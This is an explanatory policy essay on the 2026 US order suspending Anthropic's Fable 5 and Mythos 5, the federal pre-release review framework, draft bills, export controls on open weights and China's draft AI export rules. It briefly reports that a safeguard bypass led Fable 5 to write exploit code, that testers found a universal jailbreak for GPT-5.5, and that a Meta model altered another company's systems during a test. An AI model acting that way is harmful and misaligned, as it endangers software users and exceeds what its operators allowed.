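Fines and lawsuits usually come after a company has released a model. A government can also decide beforehand whether the company may release it and to whom, or order the company to withdraw a model already on sale. The United States tried this in June 2026 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, and Mythos 5, a cybersecurity model, researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, with the bypass the model identified software flaws and, in one instance, wrote code showing how someone might exploit one.

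On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The restriction even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

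The letter gave no details of the security concern. Republic World reports that officials feared hostile governments or military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could use the models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic had encouraged this fear earlier in the year by warning that hackers could misuse its Mythos model's ability to find flaws.

Anthropic objected that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness, no leading developer could release anything new. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set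 by law.

Security experts outside Anthropic agreed with the company, which was defending its own product. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also present, and said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

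If Stamos is right, attackers who lost Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with a substitute, and the order prevented almost no harm. The government may have had evidence it did not share, and a bypass that exposes minor flaws in one program might expose serious ones in another. But the officials raised neither possibility in the letter, so Anthropic and others could not assess them.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had fixed the reported weakness and added a safeguard that diverts suspicious requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. It had also agreed to give government agencies more early access to future models and to report malicious use. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, while Mythos 5 went first to additional members of Project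 Glasswing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

### Demanding a limit that a developer cannot enforce

The government wanted to block foreigners' access, but Anthropic could comply only by blocking everyone. American hospitals and software companies lost access to the models, as did the foreign intelligence agencies that worried the government. In the earlier hypothetical example of attackers and defenders, withholding a model from both sides led to more successful attacks than releasing it to both.

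Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so checking their nationality would have been a huge undertaking. OpenAI planned its scheme for verified defenders for thousands. Many people also reach Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are. If 100 million Americans submitted documents and an automatic check wrongly rejected 1% of them, a million citizens would lose access. The check would be least effective against foreign intelligence agencies, which it was meant to stop, because they could still pay an American to open an account.

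The order also seemed to require a model that nobody could jailbreak. Anthropic thinks such a model is probably impossible, and AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. The government eventually accepted much less than this, namely a repair for one known weakness, rerouting, and a promise to report abuse. Anthropic could probably have done all three while keeping Fable 5 available, at least to customers it had already vetted.

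The best defence of the order is that it made Anthropic hurry. The company had a new safeguard in less than three weeks, and might have taken longer if it had still been earning money from the model. A government may also be right to switch off a model during a serious attack, even though innocent users suffer. In that case it should order a complete withdrawal and justify this to American customers, instead of restricting foreigners and leaving the developer to find out that it must cut off everyone.

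A government could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance how serious a jailbreak has to be before a developer must withdraw a model. It might require withdrawal within a day if someone finds a universal jailbreak for serious attacks, but allow two weeks to repair a narrow weakness. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which could be the basis for such a rule.

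### The June executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which abilities make a model a "covered frontier model".

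Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. These partners get the model before the public does, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days, although press reports often describe the process as a review of up to 30 days before public release.

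The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licences for AI models. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic soon afterwards. Developers could therefore decline the review but had reason to fear the consequences. For this reason, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the framework "voluntary in name only".

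OpenAI's experience supports him. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline and the framework unfinished, OpenAI announced that it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But it accepted a phased release because the model might create unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

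OpenAI also said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks, and by August verified individuals could use it with fewer restrictions. The company had a commercial reason to object, but its objection also has merit on security grounds, because a group of 20 leaves out nearly everyone who has a network to defend.

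The executive order tells the Department of Homeland Security to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Developers' own schemes tend to neglect these kinds of organisations. OpenAI did not name Sol's first customers, so outsiders can't tell whether they included any small defenders.

### The framework in December 2026

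The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tam writes in *United States* that the federal approach was still voluntary in late November and that Congress had not passed any of the bills that would make reviews compulsory.

Six technology companies signed a separate accord with Trump in September. According to a White House statement reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised a timetable for technical controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of these commitments requires the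 companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

MacCarthy reports that the review framework "apparently" excludes open-weight models, which he attributes partly to lobbying led by Nvidia. The exclusion is hard to confirm without the framework's text. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less strictly just because more people will be able to change it.

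He is right, and the Fable 5 case strengthens his argument. The Commerce Department could get a hosted model switched off within hours, but it could not have recalled published weights, so a review before release matters more for an open-weight model. The review would have to cover versions that testers have retrained for hacking, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did.

Two proposals would replace the voluntary framework with a legal process. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks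 or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Anthropic has shared its own draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

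| Process | Who decides | When the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Export directive of 12 June | Commerce Department | When it cites a national security concern; it did not have to give details |
| Executive order of 2 June | NSA, but only on which models are covered | Never, under the framework itself |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA, under rules written by the Commerce Department | Generally, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
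| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When the risk exceeds the bill's thresholds for damage or casualties |

The congressional bill protects developers from delay by letting them go ahead with a release if the NSA fails to finish the required process in time. This encourages the government to hire enough testers, but a staff shortage could also let a dangerous model through.

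Anthropic's draft would almost certainly have prevented the Fable 5 order, since no judge would expect a bypass that found minor known flaws to cause a billion dollars of damage. But that threshold may be too high. If a model was likely to help criminals cause losses of $4 million at each of 200 hospitals, the total would be $800 million, and the government could not act unless it also expected more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The high threshold benefits Anthropic, which would rarely have to fear another shutdown. Requiring the government to convince a judge is easier to support, because officials would have to produce evidence.

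### What export controls can reach after publication

An export licence lets a government approve the transfer of a technology to a particular recipient. When a developer publishes weights, there is no such recipient, and people abroad may have copies within minutes. Gomes points out that the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

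The government could still stop an American developer from publishing its next model. Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models valuable. The controls would also do little about misuse at home, because someone running a ransomware gang within the United States wouldn't need an export licence to download a model.

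Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy identifies two, since people generally have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies. MacCarthy accepts that some people would still find a banned model, but thinks ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid anything else on the dark web.

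The ban would probably work on ordinary companies. A bank would not risk breaking the law to save money on a chatbot, and a cloud provider could not secretly sell access to a banned model. But most such companies were never going to attack anyone, so the ban would mainly prevent harm from amateurs and from honest users whose model lacks safeguards. Someone with a copy of a small model could keep running it at home. The group that attacked more than 200 organisations with ARTEX and a DeepSeek model could use servers in China, which no American ban covers. MacCarthy acknowledges the problem of foreign servers and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation.

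A narrower rule could leave the model legal and make hosts responsible for how they offer it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on open models because they fail to achieve their aims, and suggests that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access. This would protect the public better than a ban on hosting, which would send customers to foreign hosts that might have no filters.

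American politicians have considered a harsher measure, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Lawfare also describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Liability should depend on what a model can do and whether its host has taken reasonable precautions, rather than on the model's country of origin, because an altered American model can write ransomware just as well as a Chinese one.

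### Customer checks by computing providers

Governments could also require companies that rent out processors to check their customers. A cloud provider would verify who is behind a large order, ask what the processors are for, and keep records that investigators could use after an attack. The provider already knows how many processors a customer rents and for how long, so it wouldn't need to read the customer's data.

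How well this works depends on what the customer is doing. Suppose a rented processor performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take:

*10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ processor-seconds, or about 2.9 million processor-days*

A developer with 10,000 processors would need about 290 days, so no provider could overlook the order. But the modifier in the earlier legal example removed a model's refusals with 6×10¹⁸ operations, which would take one processor a little over four hours. Thousands of students and small companies place orders of that size every day.

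Customer checks could therefore help a government find a rival developer that trains a powerful model without safety limits, which was Altman's concern in 2023. They would reveal almost nothing about people who modify an existing model. They would be of some use in finding people who run the largest models, because that takes expensive hardware for as long as the model is in use. A provider could ask anyone who rents that much hardware for months whether they run a service for others and what filters it has.

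An attacker could split the work among several providers or rent processors abroad, so the checks would work best if many countries adopted them. They would also burden honest customers. If providers had to verify everyone who rents a single processor for an afternoon, students would have to submit documents to do their coursework, and the authorities would receive far more records than they could use. A high threshold would avoid this, but it would miss the people who modify models.

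### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft adds 23 AI technologies to an official catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code or helps it avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Exporting technology that helps find vulnerabilities would require a licence if the technology reaches specified benchmarks.

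The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by non-state actors and malicious organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft also serves commercial aims. It would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a leading model, whether or not the model is good at hacking.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model counts as leading if it meets any of three tests. The first is training that used at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October. The second is at least two trillion parameters, which four had, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. A developer could stay below this limit by making its model slightly smaller. The third is a place in the world's top ten for performance, safety,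 usage or some other measure. The draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts, so a developer may not know whether its model needs a licence.

Technology that is already public is exempt from the AI controls, and open-source releases of restricted technology may qualify for automatic approval. The draft would not affect copies of the DeepSeek models that attackers already use. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. The automatic approval does not extend to banned technology, so a developer might break the law by publishing a model that can attack a power grid. But once the model was public, the exemption could apply to anyone else who shared it.

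The United States and China define the export of a hosted model differently. The American directive treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export, even if the weights never left the United States. China's draft would let foreigners use restricted models through an app or an API, and would count only deployment on foreign infrastructure as an export. China's rule would be much easier to enforce, because a developer knows where it has installed its model but not every user's nationality. Under it, foreign customers of a restricted model would depend on the developer's filters, which the export controls do not require.

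The controls would also not restrict anyone inside China. The hackers behind many of the recent attacks probably work there, so they could keep using the most capable Chinese models. The draft is better suited to keeping Chinese technology from foreign criminals and competitors than to protecting foreign networks from Chinese hackers.

The ban was not yet in force in mid-November. After the public consultation had closed, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, still described the additions as proposed. Since 16 October, however, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The proposal may already have influenced developers, several of which cut the hacking abilities of their new models after it appeared. Ding and Anderson also report that China's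 top economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

### Governments or developers

A government can know things that a developer does not. The NSA has classified information about foreign hackers and weaknesses in American systems, and Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace the agency. A government can also compare several companies' models, which is essential for judging marginal risk. But the developer understands its own model better and sees how people use it. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department either did not compare the model with its substitutes or did not disclose the comparison. A joint review before release should lead to better decisions than the government or the developer could make alone.

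Governments also have a stronger claim than Anthropic or OpenAI to make decisions that affect the whole country, because nobody elected these companies and both earn more when they release more. But an elected government can still abuse this power. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the company was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. This doesn't prove that the Fable 5 order was political retaliation, but the government can't dispel that suspicion without publishing evidence for the order. A right to appeal to a judge would help both the company and officials who act honestly.

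A government can stop a hosted model very quickly, as Anthropic discovered, but it tends to approve one more slowly. The leading closed models are only four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones at hacking. If open-weight developers keep to their schedule and the government takes the full 30 days before letting even trusted partners use a new model, defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of their head start. The NSA could avoid much of this loss by letting a few defenders start work while it finishes its tests.

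The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried the agency. That doesn't justify hiding the review procedure, because developers need to know which kinds of models the framework covers, how long a review can last and how to challenge the result, and none of this would help an attacker. OpenAI publishes which customers can apply for which models, so in this respect it has been more open than the government.

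Foreign users have the least protection under either arrangement, because they can't vote for the American government and can only switch providers. The June directive treated a British hospital the same way as a Russian intelligence agency. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), companies may now need to consider internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. A foreign company that might lose its model overnight has good reason to build its products on a downloadable one, even one with weaker safety limits. The United States could reduce this risk by exempting organisations that a developer has verified, wherever they are, and by giving everyone else enough notice to switch models unless an attack is under way.
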